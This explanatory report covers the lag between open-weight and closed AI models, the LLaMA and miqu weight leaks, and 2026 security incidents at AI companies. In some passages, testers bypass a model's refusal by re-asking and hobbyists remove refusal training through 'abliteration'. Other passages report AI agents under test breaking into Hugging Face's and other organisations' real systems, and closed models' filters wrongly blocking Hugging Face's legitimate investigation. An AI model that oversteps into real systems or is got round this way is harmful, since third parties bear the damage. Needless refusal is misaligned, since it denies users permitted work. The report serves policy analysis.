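# Leaked and stolen model weights and the lag between open and closed AI models

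## What is the lag between open and closed models, and what argument rests on it?

A trained AI model, such as the one behind ChatGPT, is a very large collection of numbers called *weights*. Training adjusts the weights, which determine how the model responds to any input. If the developer publishes the weights for anyone to download, the model is an *open-weight model*. The Chinese companies DeepSeek and Moonshot AI (maker of the Kimi models) publish weights, as do OpenAI and Google for some of their smaller models. A *closed model*, such as Anthropic's Claude, is one whose developer keeps the weights private and lets people use the model only through a website, an app or a programming interface.

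The most capable models at any given time, the *frontier models*, have mostly been closed. Open-weight models that match them tend to be released some months later, and this delay is called the *lag*. Some researchers and officials regard the lag as a safety margin because it gives society time to prepare before a new capability reaches people whom nobody can supervise. If someone leaked or stole a closed model's weights, the margin for that model would vanish at once.

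An "open-weight" release shares less than an "open source" one. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) point out in *Beyond the Binary* that many "open" releases leave out the training data or the full code, so outsiders cannot rebuild the model from scratch. This hardly matters for misuse, because anyone who has the weights can run the model and change it.

### Who controls a model after release

A company that offers a closed model has power over its users because it processes every request on machines it controls. Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, lists what the company can still do after release: update safety filters, monitor use, revoke access, or shut the system down. Anthropic used some of these powers when it found people using Claude "in ways that could support biological weapons development". According to CBS News' *Open-weight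 AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*, the company banned and reported the accounts and used the findings to strengthen its safeguards.

Someone who holds the weights, an *uncontrolled user*, runs the model on hardware of their choice, and no request passes through the developer. They can copy the weights, pass them on, retrain the model on new examples, or store each number with fewer bits (*quantisation*), which saves memory but somewhat reduces quality. The developer cannot recall the weights. It can write a licence that forbids certain uses, but Özcan and colleagues cite allegations that Meta's open-weight models were used for Chinese military purposes despite such a clause.

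The training that makes models decline harmful requests is one safeguard that stays with the weights, but it is weak. Hobbyists remove it with a technique called abliteration, and CBS News counted more than 8,000 models under that word on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models. In the evaluations behind *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026 by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused a hacking task, but testers got past the refusal by asking again a few times.

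Controlling access to a model by offering it only as a service can also block legitimate users. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's servers in the summer of 2026, Hugging Face's staff wanted to use advanced closed models to investigate. CBS News reported that the models' safety filters wrongly flagged the work as an attack and blocked it, and the company turned to open-weight models.

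### How researchers measure the lag

Researchers measure the lag on a common scale, usually a *benchmark* (a fixed set of test tasks) or an index that combines many benchmarks. They take an open-weight model's score, find the first closed model that reached it, and count the days between the two.

Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured the lag on 3 December 2026 with an index from Artificial Analysis, a company that tests models. The best open-weight model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 337, against 368 for the closed leader, Claude Fable 5.2. An earlier closed model, Claude Fable 5.1, had reached Kimi's level 64 days before Moonshot published Kimi's weights on 4 November. By 3 December the lag had grown to 93 days because no better open-weight model had come out. "Lag" can therefore mean the lag at release, which is fixed, or the current lag, which grows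 by a day every day until a stronger open-weight model reduces it.

Raschka's figures for earlier releases show no steady trend: 71 days for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, 130 for DeepSeek-R1 and 95 for Kimi K3. The lag also differs by country. The best open-weight model from an American company, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind on the day Raschka measured, about three months more than Kimi K3.

The most careful general estimate, dated 29 May 2026, comes from Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress. Epoch AI found that open-weight models had lagged closed ones by an average of four months since January 2026. Its researchers compared models using the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, they took the best open-weight model available, found the most recent date on which the best closed model was not significantly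 better, and counted the days since. Benchmark scores are noisy, so they resampled their data many times and refitted the index on each sample. They counted the older closed model as not significantly better if the open-weight model beat it in at least 5% of the samples.

That test is generous, since an open-weight model that loses in 94 samples out of 100 still passes. Requiring the open-weight model to have the higher score outright raised the average lag from four months to six, which is probably closer to what most people mean by "as good as". The average gap in scores was 8 points (90% interval 7 to 11), about the distance between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

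In October 2025 Epoch AI had estimated the lag since January 2023 at 3.5 months, with a 90% interval of 1.1 to 5.3 months. The May estimate of four months is thin evidence that the gap has widened, because it lies well inside the earlier interval and the method had changed. The October analysis measured how long open models took to reach each level of ability after closed models did, while the May analysis measured, for each day, the age of the closed frontier that the best open-weight model could match.

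For hacking ability, by contrast, the lag seems to be shrinking. AISI tested models on 70 short cybersecurity tasks, with five attempts at each, and on "cyber ranges", simulated networks in which a model has to carry out an attack from the first foothold to the end. On the short tasks, GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026, did about as well as the best closed models of February. On a simulated corporate network, where a full attack takes 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours, it got as far as Claude Opus 4.5, from November 2025. AISI therefore puts the lag at four to seven months, down from the six to ten it found in internal tests of open-weight models from January to September 2025. It considers the network result weaker evidence because it rests on fewer tests, and says its setup probably understates what open-weight models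 can do. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* reaches the upper end of the same range using Epoch's cybersecurity index and a newer model, GLM-5.3.

Older and broader estimates of the lag are longer. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) gave four to eight months, using other organisations' data. According to Zhang, the International AI Safety Report (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, February 2026) repeats an Epoch AI estimate of six months to a year. Özcan and colleagues quote a 2024 report in which Epoch estimated 5 to 22 months, depending on the task. For late 2026, three to seven months is a reasonable working range.

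### What an average over benchmarks hides

An index combines many abilities into one number, but someone planning an attack may need only one of them. In August 2025 OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model. Zhang reports that in OpenAI's own tests it came within 1.2 percentage points of o3, the company's closed frontier model, on questions about practical know-how in biological laboratory work. At the time, o3 was less than four months old. On Epoch's general index, gpt-oss-120b still trails o3, 140.8 to 147.3. Anyone relying on the index would have concluded that open models gained this ability later than they did.

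Kimi K3's ranking also varies by task. An analysis by the research firm RedMonk in September 2026, reported in @IT's *企業が使うAIモデル、1年半で6割超が「中国製」に*, placed it third on one programming benchmark, tenth on a benchmark of practical office work, and often first on tests of long-running autonomous tasks. Its successor, Kimi K3.1 Pro, beat OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on a test of financial research, according to PYMNTS's *Open Models Crowd the Top as Kimi and Mistral Match the Frontier*. But open-weight models trail closed ones by about seven months at reasoning about photographs of half-assembled IKEA furniture, according to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*.

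Public benchmarks also make open-weight models look better than they are. Developers can tune a model towards public tests, and Epoch's researchers think that open-weight developers do this more aggressively, since their models tend to do worse on private tests. *How far behind are open models*, a post on the forum LessWrong, suggests that public benchmarks understate the gap by almost a factor of two. Some of that difference may arise because people who run private tests often use outside hosting companies, and a badly configured host makes an open-weight model look worse than it is.

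A lag in months does not measure the gap in ability. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (2026) reports that on 17 June 2026 GLM-5.2 scored 51 on Artificial Analysis's main index, matching a closed model 3.4 months older, while the leading closed model scored 60. The same 3.4-month lag could accompany a small difference in ability or a very large one, depending on how fast the frontier has just moved. AISI makes this caveat about its own result, which put GLM-5.2 four months behind. Two closed models of April 2026, Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, brought some of the largest jumps in hacking ability that the institute had ever seen. The four-month lag is measured against models from before those jumps, so it does not show how long open-weight models will take to repeat them.

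All of these problems affect extrapolation. In June 2026, Doubleword's *A Frontier Open Source LLM Will Be Released On 3rd December 2026* extended a trend line on a single index and found that the lag would reach zero on 3 December, but warned that one benchmark could not support that conclusion. The warning was right, since Raschka measured a lag of 93 days for that date.

Two problems with dating models remain, and both can make the lag look shorter than it is. First, open-weight developers increasingly announce a model well before they publish its weights, so a lag measured to the announcement is too short. RedMonk's analysis gives a gap of 96 days for Llama 3.1, whereas Meta released Llama 2 on the day it announced it. Second, developers of closed models may finish a model long before they release it, or never release it widely, and Epoch's index includes only models with enough public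 test results. The lag is longer than any published figure if it is measured from the day a capability first exists inside a company.

### The buffer argument

AISI describes the gap as a "preparation time" for people who defend computer systems, who can use the best closed models to find and repair weaknesses before attackers have equally good models without safeguards. The same reasoning applies to other dangers. The *buffer argument* has these premises:

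1. The least cautious users, and those with the worst intentions, run open-weight models, because no provider can stop them there.
2. Open-weight models are months behind the best closed models.
3. Dangerous capabilities therefore appear first in closed models, where a provider can monitor, refuse and cut off users.
4. The delay is long enough for defenders, developers and governments to do something useful with it.

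According to this argument, the world therefore gets a warning and some time to act before a dangerous capability is beyond anyone's control. The argument has defenders and critics, and the critics dispute different premises. Measurements of the lag support the claim that open-weight models are months behind, though the delay for a single ability may be much shorter than the average. The measurements do not cover who runs which model. The Claude case shows that some people with alarming aims use closed models too, although the provider could act in that case, as the argument predicts.

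The list is also incomplete. It needs a fifth premise, which people who make the argument rarely state:

5. **Closed weights stay closed for as long as the lag lasts.**

Without the fifth premise, the step from "open-weight models are months behind" to "dangerous capabilities appear first where a provider can respond" fails, because a closed model can become freely available overnight. The lag figures can't support this premise because they all date open-weight models from releases that their developers chose to make, so the premise is already built into them.

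Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, puts the point in a form that makes it easy to see what a leak does. Suppose that a developer gives selected defenders early access to a model and publishes it at a later date $\tau$. Let $T_P$ be the time the defenders need to put protection in place, and $T_S$ the time at which a capable adversary gets an adequate substitute in some other way. The head start is real only if

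$$T_P < \min\{T_S, \tau\}.$$

Commey lists several ways the adversary could get a substitute: independent development, theft, leakage, distillation, access through intermediaries, and releases by rival companies. The adversary needs only one of these routes to succeed, so $T_S$ is the shortest of their waiting times. If the routes are independent and route $j$ succeeds at a constant rate of $\lambda_j$ times a year, the expected wait is $1/\sum_j \lambda_j$ years. Ordinary open-weight releases contribute one large term to that sum. The *leak rate*, the expected number of times a year that usable frontier weights reach the public without the developer's consent, contributes another. The constant rate is a simplification, as Commey acknowledges, because real releases come in bursts.

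### Four events that go by the name of "leak"

News reports and policy debates use "leak" for at least four different events. They differ in who holds the weights afterwards.

| Event | What happens | Who then holds the closed model's weights | Can the provider still stop the use? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leak | Someone to whom the developer gave access to the weights publishes them | Anyone who downloads them | No |
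| Theft | Someone with no right to the weights takes them | The thief, and the public if the thief publishes them | No |
| Unauthorised access | People whom the provider has not admitted use the model through its service | Only the developer | Yes, once it notices |
| Distillation | Another company trains its own model on the closed model's outputs | Only the developer | It can block further copying, but has no control over the new model |

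Unauthorised access can do serious harm while it lasts, but the fifth premise still holds because the provider runs the model and can shut the intruder out.

Distillation copies a model's abilities without copying its weights, so it helps open-weight developers catch up and shortens the lag. That weakens the argument that rests on the lag, though the measured figures already include any effect distillation has had so far. The White House sharpened its accusations of illicit distillation against Chinese companies in late July 2026, less than a week after Moonshot published Kimi K3. @IT notes that model companies bring such complaints as breaches of their terms of service, since it is unclear whether copyright covers weights.

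A leak breaks the fifth premise for everyone at once. Meta's LLaMA leaked in 2023, and a model from the French company Mistral leaked in 2024. If a state agency instead steals weights and keeps them to itself, the premise fails only for that agency. The public lag stays the same, and the buffer still works against everyone else. Ordinary uncontrolled users get the stolen weights only if the thief, or someone who later obtains them, publishes them.

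The damage to the buffer also depends on when the leak happens. The *time gained by a leak* is how much sooner the public gets a capability than it would have from the next equally good open-weight release. If the lag is four months, a leak on the day of a model's release gains four months, and a leak three months later gains one. A leak while the company is still testing the model in private gains more than four months.

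## What happened when LLaMA and a Mistral model leaked?

Meta's LLaMA appeared on a file-sharing network in March 2023, and the Mistral model appeared on Hugging Face in January 2024. As far as anyone has established, both leaks came from people the developers had given the weights to. Neither model was the best of its time, but enough is public about both to trace how they spread and estimate how much time each leak gained.

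### Meta sends LLaMA to researchers

On 24 February 2023 Meta announced LLaMA, a family of four language models with 7, 13, 33 and 65 billion parameters (the numbers that make up a model's weights, whose count measures its size). According to Meta's *Introducing LLaMA* (2023), the company wanted researchers without large computing budgets to be able to study such models, and it offered them the weights under a noncommercial licence. It decided case by case whether to grant access to applicants from universities, governments, civil society groups and industrial laboratories.

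LLaMA was therefore only partly open. The public could not get the weights, but Meta gave copies to approved recipients from the start and relied on its approval process and licence to stop them from passing the weights on.

The models were worth having because they performed well for their size. Touvron, Lavril and colleagues (2023) reported in *LLaMA* that the 13-billion-parameter version beat OpenAI's GPT-3 on most benchmarks with less than a tenth as many parameters, and that it ran on a single graphics processor. They had trained the models only on publicly available text, and training the largest took about 21 days on 2,048 processors. All four were *base models*, which continue whatever text a user types in. Meta had not trained them to hold a conversation or to decline harmful requests.

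### The torrent and the takedowns

On 3 March, a week after the announcement, someone posted a torrent of LLaMA on 4chan, an anonymous message board. A torrent lets people download pieces of a file from one another's computers, so there is no central server to shut down. Researchers who had downloaded the files told The Verge that they were genuine (*Meta's powerful AI language model has leaked online*), and one of them, Matthew Di Ferrante, had found that they matched Meta's official copy. Meta would not discuss where the leak came from. Joelle Pineau, managing director of Meta AI, said only that some people had "tried to circumvent the approval process".

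The fullest account of the following days comes from Shawn Presser, an independent AI researcher who helped spread the files. Under his online name, shawwn, he published the transcript of an interview he gave The Verge on 6 March. He said the leaker had accidentally included in the torrent the personal link Meta had sent them for downloading the model. Presser concluded that the leaker was an approved recipient, not a Meta employee, and he expected Meta to identify them easily. Meta has not confirmed this, though Pineau's remark is consistent with it.

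The link still worked, and Presser announced it publicly. Meta shut it off within two hours. About 90 minutes later, Presser had a complete copy on his own storage and directed people there instead. He assumed that thousands of people downloaded it, a guess based on the attention his announcement got.

Meta then turned to copyright. Vice's *Facebook's Powerful Large Language Model Leaks Online* reported that within days the company was filing takedown requests, and Clement Delangue, the chief executive of Hugging Face, was warning users not to upload LLaMA weights. On 20 March a contractor acting for Meta (2023) sent GitHub, the main site for sharing program code, a notice naming one repository in Presser's account. More than a hundred people had copied it, and the contractor alleged that most of the copies also infringed, so GitHub applied the notice to the whole network of 403 repositories.

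The letter removed a large number of pages, but it went out 17 days after the torrent and could only affect a website whose owner was willing to comply. People who already had the files kept them, and the torrent did not depend on GitHub. One reader commenting on Slashdot's *Facebook's Powerful Large Language Model Leaks Online* pointed out that a link to the torrent had been on Meta's own GitHub page for days, in a change that an outsider had proposed to Meta's code. The reader wondered whether the leak was a publicity stunt, but carelessness explains the link just as well.

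The takedowns also rested on the doubtful assumption that copyright covers weights. Meta's legal position did influence people who wanted to stay on good terms with the company. In March a team at Stanford University built Alpaca, a version of LLaMA tuned to follow instructions, and held back the tuned weights while it discussed releasing them with Meta. *Runaway LLaMA*, a newsletter article from that month, concluded that bad actors would use the leaked copy while conscientious researchers kept to the rules. Chris Meserole of the Brookings Institution similarly complained in CyberScoop's *Powerful Meta large language model widely available online* that Meta had ended up "in the worst place of all", with a model still fairly closed to the general public but open to any malicious person who looked for it.

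### What people did with the leaked files

Presser recalled that for several days the consensus on Twitter was that LLaMA was bad. He traced the problem to the default settings in Meta's text-generation code, which made the model repeat itself endlessly. After changing a few of them, he judged the output close to GPT-3's. For those first days, people had the weights but lacked the ordinary know-how to use them well, until one knowledgeable person solved the problem for everyone else.

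Hardware was the more serious limit. Stella Biderman, who directs the non-profit research group EleutherAI, told The Verge that most people did not own machines able to run the largest version. Di Ferrante, who did get LLaMA working, had a workstation with four graphics processors. But the smaller versions needed less computing power, and people quickly found ways to reduce the hardware required. According to *Runaway LLaMA*, one user ran the 65-billion-parameter model on a single data-centre processor, which Presser said cost about $2 an hour to rent, and the programmer Simon Willison ran the 13-billion-parameter model on a MacBook with 64 gigabytes of memory. Today's frontier models are far larger, so people may not be able to run a leaked one as easily.

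Derived models followed within weeks. The best-known description of that period is a leaked memo by a Google employee, published in SemiAnalysis' *Google "We Have No Moat, And Neither Does OpenAI"*. The employee called LLaMA the first really capable model that the open-source community had obtained, and described "just days between major developments". Barely a month after LLaMA leaked, volunteers had added the conversational tuning that Meta had left out. The employee warned that customers would not pay Google for a restricted model when free ones of similar quality were available.

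The memo credits the leak with all of this, which is probably too much. Meta had planned for researchers like those at Stanford to build on LLaMA, and some of the work would have happened without the torrent. Alfredo Ortega, a software engineer who turned the 13-billion-parameter model into a chatbot called BasedGPT, said that he had downloaded it legitimately. The torrent added people who would not have applied or whom Meta would have turned down, and made it impossible to tell them apart from approved users afterwards.

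### Reactions in the press and the Senate

Security researchers expected misuse, and Jeffrey Ladish predicted a flood of personalised spam and phishing (fraudulent messages that trick people into giving up passwords or money). Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, wrote in his newsletter, which CyberScoop quoted, that nobody knew everything these models could do, so each widely distributed one was another chance for somebody to discover a dangerous ability in it. The computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan were unconvinced. They wrote that people had been forecasting a wave of malicious use for some time, but there did not seem to be any documented cases.

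Biderman raised a different objection, that companies would become less willing to share models with researchers if people abused good-faith attempts to do so. That was a sensible worry, but Meta immediately told reporters that it stood by its approach to releasing models, and Fortune (2023) noted that the company did not intend to give up open research.

On 6 June 2023, three months after the LLaMA leak, Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley, the senior Democrat and senior Republican on the Senate's subcommittee on privacy and technology, wrote to Mark Zuckerberg (US Senate, 2023). They put "leak" in quotation marks and argued that Meta had protected the model so lightly that it should have known LLaMA would spread. To show the difference that refusals make, they said LLaMA wrote a note in which the sender pretends to be someone's son and asks for money, which ChatGPT declined to write. They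 asked Meta to answer nine sets of questions by 15 June, including how many researchers it had approved, how it had vetted them, what it had done to limit the damage, and whether it had considered offering access through a service instead.

The senators also acknowledged that open models help outsiders find weaknesses and keep a few large companies from dominating the field. Even so, people in open-source AI took the letter as a threat, according to VentureBeat, a technology news site. The site also reported that Zuckerberg declined to comment beyond reaffirming Meta's commitment to open science.

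Six weeks later, on 18 July, Meta released Llama 2, with weights that anyone could download and businesses could use. *Llama 2* (Touvron, Martin and colleagues, 2023) described versions with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters, along with versions tuned for conversation and for safety. The team held back a 34-billion version because they had not had time to test it thoroughly for harmful behaviour. In March, Presser had guessed that some clever research group would turn LLaMA into something like ChatGPT "within a year or so", and four and a half months later Meta had done much the same with LLaMA's successor.

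### An anonymous upload called miqu

Ten months after the LLaMA leak, around 28 January 2024, a user calling themselves "Miqu Dev" uploaded a model named miqu-1-70b to Hugging Face with almost no explanation. The same day, an anonymous user, possibly the same person, posted a link to it on 4chan.

Users worked out the model's origin from small clues. The uploader had noted that it expected input in the format that Mistral's models use. Maxime Labonne, a machine-learning scientist at JPMorgan Chase whose post VentureBeat quoted, wondered whether its name, miqu, stood for "Mistral quantized", and the files were in fact quantised. The model also performed suspiciously well. Second State, a software company that wrote about miqu that week, relayed a test in which it scored just below Mistral Medium on MT-Bench, a benchmark of conversation. Mistral Medium was a closed model that Mistral sold access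 to.

For a few days people argued about whether the model was a stolen Mistral Medium, an independent model trained to imitate it, or a stunt by Mistral, which had released an earlier model by torrent without explanation. On 31 January Arthur Mensch, Mistral's chief executive, settled the question by writing on X that an "over-enthusiastic employee" of an early-access customer had leaked it. He said it was a quantised and watermarked copy of an old model, which Mistral had made by retraining Meta's Llama 2 to start working quickly with a few selected customers. Pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from large amounts of text, had finished on 27 September 2023, the day Mistral released its first open-weight model, Mistral 7B. The leaked model was therefore four months old.

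A *watermark* here is a hidden mark in a copy. If each recipient's copy carries a different one, the developer can tell whose copy leaked. Mensch did not say how Mistral identified the customer, but it was probably through the watermark, which did not stop the copy from circulating.

The Decoder's *Unintentional AI leak from Mistral becomes an unexpected powerhouse* reported that Mistral appeared to have no plans to have the files removed. Mensch commented on the Hugging Face page that the uploader "might consider attribution". The only request for removal came from a user, who opened a discussion on the page titled *Ethical issue(s)* and argued that leaving the model up would discourage companies from contributing to Hugging Face. The replies were mostly mocking. One person promised to upload the model again if it disappeared, and others said they were already putting copies elsewhere.

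### How good the leaked models were

MMLU, a benchmark of multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, is the most convenient measure for both leaks because people used it widely in 2023 and 2024 and nearly every relevant model has a score. The table gives the scores that Touvron and colleagues published for LLaMA and its rivals in February 2023.

| Model | Developer | Weights | MMLU score (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
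| code-davinci-002 | OpenAI | Closed | 77.4 |
| PaLM 540B | Google | Closed | 69.3 |
| Chinchilla 70B | DeepMind | Closed | 67.5 |
| LLaMA 65B | Meta | Leaked on 3 March | 63.4 |
| Flan-T5-XXL | Google | Open | 55.1 |
| GLM | Tsinghua University | Open | 44.8 |
| GPT-NeoX | EleutherAI | Open | 33.6 |

On MMLU, LLaMA was 14 points behind the best closed model and 8 points ahead of the best open one. The 8-point lead understates LLaMA's advantage, because Google had tuned Flan-T5-XXL to follow instructions, which raises MMLU scores, while LLaMA 65B was a base model. When Touvron and colleagues briefly tuned LLaMA in the same way, it reached 68.9, nearly 14 points above Flan-T5-XXL. The gap to the best closed model widened on 14 March, 11 days after the torrent appeared, when OpenAI released GPT-4, which scored 86.4.

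The evidence for miqu is much weaker because no laboratory published a careful evaluation of it. The only available MMLU score, 74, comes from XAGI Labs' *Miqu confirmed to be an early Mistral-medium checkpoint*, a summary of hobbyists' conversations on Discord. The summary also states that Mistral's chief executive, Mensch, confirmed the results, but he confirmed where the model came from, and his statement contains no score.

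By that figure, miqu was 12 points behind GPT-4, which was then ten months old, and 5 points ahead of Llama 2 70B, the model Mistral had started from. But Qwen-72B, an open-weight model that Alibaba had published at the end of November 2023, scored higher than miqu on MMLU, at about 77 by Alibaba's own figures.

Miqu did better on other tests. TechBriefly (2024) quoted a user who had run EQ-Bench, a test of how well a model judges people's emotions, on his own machine and got a score of 83.5, higher than any other model except GPT-4. He argued that the score reflected general ability, since EQ-Bench scores have a 0.97 correlation with MMLU scores across models. Even with that correlation, a model can do unusually well on one of the two tests, and miqu's MMLU score suggests that it did so on EQ-Bench. According to The Decoder, users also found miqu as good as or better than Mixtral, Mistral's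 best open-weight model at the time, on most tests. A Hugging Face *Discussion Thread* about the leak reached the same view after what it calls quick testing. These are informal results from enthusiasts, some of whom were excited about having caught a secret model.

### How much time each leak gained

The natural comparison for LLaMA is Llama 2, which Meta released on 18 July 2023, 137 days after the torrent. Touvron and colleagues tested both generations with the same software, and the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 scored 68.9 on MMLU, against 63.4 for the 65-billion-parameter LLaMA. They also tested the strongest open rivals released in between. Falcon-40B scored 55.4 and MPT-30B scored 46.9, so by this measure none of them had caught up with LLaMA before Meta published its successor. Meta was evaluating its own models, but for competitors' models the researchers always used the better of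 their own result and the best published one.

LLaMA's weights leaked 7 days after Meta announced the model. Llama 2 came out 144 days after that announcement, so the leak shortened the wait for publicly available weights by 137 days, nearly the most it could have.

The figure of 137 days is doubtful for several reasons, one of which is that the answer depends on a user's hardware. Llama 2 did little to help someone whose machine could hold the 33-billion-parameter LLaMA, which scored 57.8, but nothing larger. Llama 2's 13-billion version scored 54.8, and Meta had held back the 34-billion version that would have matched the older model. The leak gained that person more than 137 days, but it gained nothing for a researcher whom Meta had already approved.

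Any estimate of the time gained is also uncertain because nobody can observe what would have happened without the leak. One commenter's claim in the *Ethical issue(s)* discussion that Llama 2 would not exist without the leak seems too strong, because the LLaMA paper, which predates the leak, had already announced plans to release larger models trained on more data. If the claim were true, 137 days would be far too low, because the public would otherwise have had to wait for another company to catch up. The leak may still have influenced how freely or how soon Meta released Llama 2, in which case the true figure is somewhat higher than 137 days. The figure would also be higher if the burst of volunteer work described in the Google memo helped other developers build open models faster.

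On MMLU, open models did not lag behind miqu, because Qwen-72B was already available when miqu leaked and scored at least as high. Among later releases, the obvious match is Llama 3 70B, which Meta released on 18 April 2024, 81 days after the leak. Meta reported an MMLU score of 82 for the conversational version, 8 points above the figure for miqu, so a model only as good as miqu could have come sooner. Mistral released Mixtral 8x22B on 10 April, 73 days after the leak, and reported a score of about 78.

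| Leak | Compared with | Released | Days gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 65B, 3 March 2023 | Llama 2 70B | 18 July 2023 | 137 |
| miqu, 28 January 2024 | Llama 3 70B | 18 April 2024 | 81 |
| miqu, 28 January 2024 | Mixtral 8x22B | 10 April 2024 | 73 |
| miqu, 28 January 2024 | Qwen-72B | 30 November 2023 | 0 |

Eighty-one days is best read as an upper limit for miqu. Users who preferred it to every open-weight model they had tried gained something, but anyone who wanted the best general knowledge in a downloadable model gained nothing. Quantisation also makes the comparison slightly less certain, because the developers' scores for Llama 3 and Qwen are for full-precision models, while miqu was available only in quantised form. Another user soon posted what Labonne called an "unquantized" version, but converting the numbers back to a longer format does not recover the detail lost in quantisation.

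Miqu's age also reduced the gain from its leak. If the customer's employee had leaked it on the day its pretraining finished, the gain measured against Llama 3 would have been 204 days, but 123 of those days had passed by the time of the actual leak.

### Misuse

People put LLaMA to unpleasant uses, but there is very little record of serious harm. Blumenthal and Hawley looked for examples and found one, in which people had used the model to write profiles and automate conversations on the dating app Tinder. They also mentioned that Stanford had taken its public Alpaca demonstration offline because it gave false and troubling answers, but that was a fault in the chatbot, not misuse. Users of Ortega's BasedGPT got it to produce hate speech, but Ortega got his copy of LLaMA from Meta, so that case isn't evidence of harm from the leak.

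There are no comparable reports of misuse for miqu. Commenters worried about Mistral's revenue and hardly at all about safety. The *Discussion Thread* expressed concern for the company because it took the leaked model to be Mistral Medium, which it called Mistral's "main cash cow". However, the articles about miqu appeared within days of the leak, which was probably too early to report much misuse even if it was coming.

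The lack of known cases is some evidence that there was little or no misuse, since journalists and senators had good reason to look for it in 2023. But the evidence is limited because such misuse is hard to detect. A fraudster who runs leaked weights at home leaves no record with any provider, and a phishing email does not show which model wrote it. From July 2023, fraudsters could also use Llama 2, so even one known to have used a Meta model might not have used the leaked weights.

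The capabilities of these models matter more than whether anyone caught their users. In early 2023 LLaMA could write persuasive spam, but so could ChatGPT, which the senators said criminals were already using for phishing and malware. Neither leaked model could hack at anything like the level AISI measured in 2026 models. Few people suffered from these leaks, but that is weak evidence about what would happen if a model that can attack a company's network on its own leaked.

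### What the two leaks had in common

Both leaks began after the developer gave the weights to outsiders. Meta sent them to researchers it had vetted to some degree, and Mistral gave them to a few customers because that was the quickest way to start doing business. One careless or enthusiastic recipient can make a model public, so the risk grows with the number of copies. Developers that keep the weights on their own machines avoid this risk, although someone could still steal the weights or an employee could leak them. Most frontier models are kept this way, so LLaMA and miqu are poor guides to how often a frontier model will leak.

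The two leaks are more useful for showing what happens after weights get out. Meta demanded removal and Mistral did not, but both models' weights stayed available. Meta's fastest and most effective step was disabling its own download link within two hours, which delayed people by about an hour and a half.

Both companies released better models within months. Meta published Llama 2 for everyone. Mistral released a closed model, Mistral Large, in late February 2024 and the open-weight Mixtral 8x22B in April. The leaked copies then lost most of their value because people could legally download a better model. This happened because the developers were willing to publish weights themselves. If a model leaked from a company that never publishes weights, its advantage would last until another developer's open-weight model caught up, which would take roughly three to seven months for a new frontier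 model in late 2026.

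## Have the weights of a frontier model ever been leaked or stolen?

No developer or government has publicly confirmed that a frontier model's weights were leaked or stolen. Bengio and colleagues wrote in the International AI Safety Report that no theft of model weights had been confirmed and publicly documented as of December 2025. They treat leaks separately from theft, so this is consistent with the LLaMA and miqu leaks. People who had received the weights legitimately seem to have leaked both models, and neither was a frontier model.

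The count of zero depends on which models one includes. In October 2022, intruders stole the weights of image models from NovelAI, a small company that sells AI-generated stories and pictures, and the models soon spread by torrent. But NovelAI had built them on Stable Diffusion, an image generator whose weights were already public, so the case is a poor guide to what would happen at a frontier laboratory.

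Nothing that became public between January and December 2026 appears to change the count of known leaks or thefts of frontier model weights, though a theft could have stayed secret. A lot of other material did get out of AI companies in 2026, and news reports described several of these incidents as leaks.

### What got out in 2026

| Incident | Who got in | What they reached | Did they take weights? |
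|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's unpublished drafts, March | Anyone who searched an unsecured data store | Close to 3,000 files | No |
| Claude Code, March | The public | Source code of a programming tool | No |
| Claude Mythos Preview, April | Members of a private chat group | Use of the model | No sign of it |
| Hugging Face, July | OpenAI's agents, during a test | Internal datasets and credentials | None reported |
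| Anthropic's business software, October | Cathedral, a security start-up | Staff, sales and IT data, internal messages | No, according to Anthropic |

The public first heard of Anthropic's Mythos model because of a badly configured website. Fortune (2026) found that anyone could search and download unpublished material linked to the company's blog, including a draft announcement of the model. Anthropic blamed human error and closed public access to the material after Fortune alerted it.

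In the same month, the source code of Claude Code became public. Software developers install this program so that Claude can work on their projects, and it sends their requests to a model running on remote servers. Readers of the code can learn how Anthropic instructs the model and what the company may be planning, but the code does not contain the weights.

The Mythos Preview case in April came closer to a loss of control. Anthropic considered the model too dangerous for general release and offered it to about 40 companies, including Apple and Google, to help them strengthen their defences. Members of a private Discord group were using it on the day of the announcement, according to a Bloomberg report relayed in *A group of users leaked Anthropic’s AI model Mythos by reportedly guessing* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). One member was an Anthropic contractor. The group combined that person's access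 with information that hackers had earlier obtained from Mercor, a start-up that supplies AI training services, and guessed where to find the model.

According to The Decoder's *Unauthorized users breach Anthropic's restricted Mythos AI model*, the group used Mythos for harmless tasks such as building simple websites, and Bloomberg's source said the group could also access other unreleased Anthropic models.

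Despite the headline on Quiroz-Gutierrez's article, this was unauthorised access, not a leak. The group sent requests to the model, and no report suggests that anyone held its weights. There was no indication that the access went beyond the contractor's environment. David Lindner, a security executive whom Quiroz-Gutierrez interviewed, reasoned that if a random Discord group could get in, China already had. He may be right, but this is a guess, and the same kind of access would not give China a copy of the model.

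The evidence about weights is less complete for the July intrusion into Hugging Face. The company's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, reported the loss of a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials. Hugging Face found no evidence that the intruder had tampered with public models, and it was still checking whether the intrusion had affected partners' or customers' data. The disclosure does not mention the site's private repositories, which can contain weights. Hugging Face did not yet know who was responsible. According to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026), OpenAI later disclosed that several of its models had accessed Hugging Face's infrastructure during testing.

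That disclosure led Anthropic to review more than 141,000 of its own cybersecurity test runs. It found that three of its models had compromised systems belonging to three organisations, because a misunderstanding with a testing partner had left the test environment connected to the internet. Axios did not report that any weights were removed, though people sometimes describe such incidents as models "escaping".

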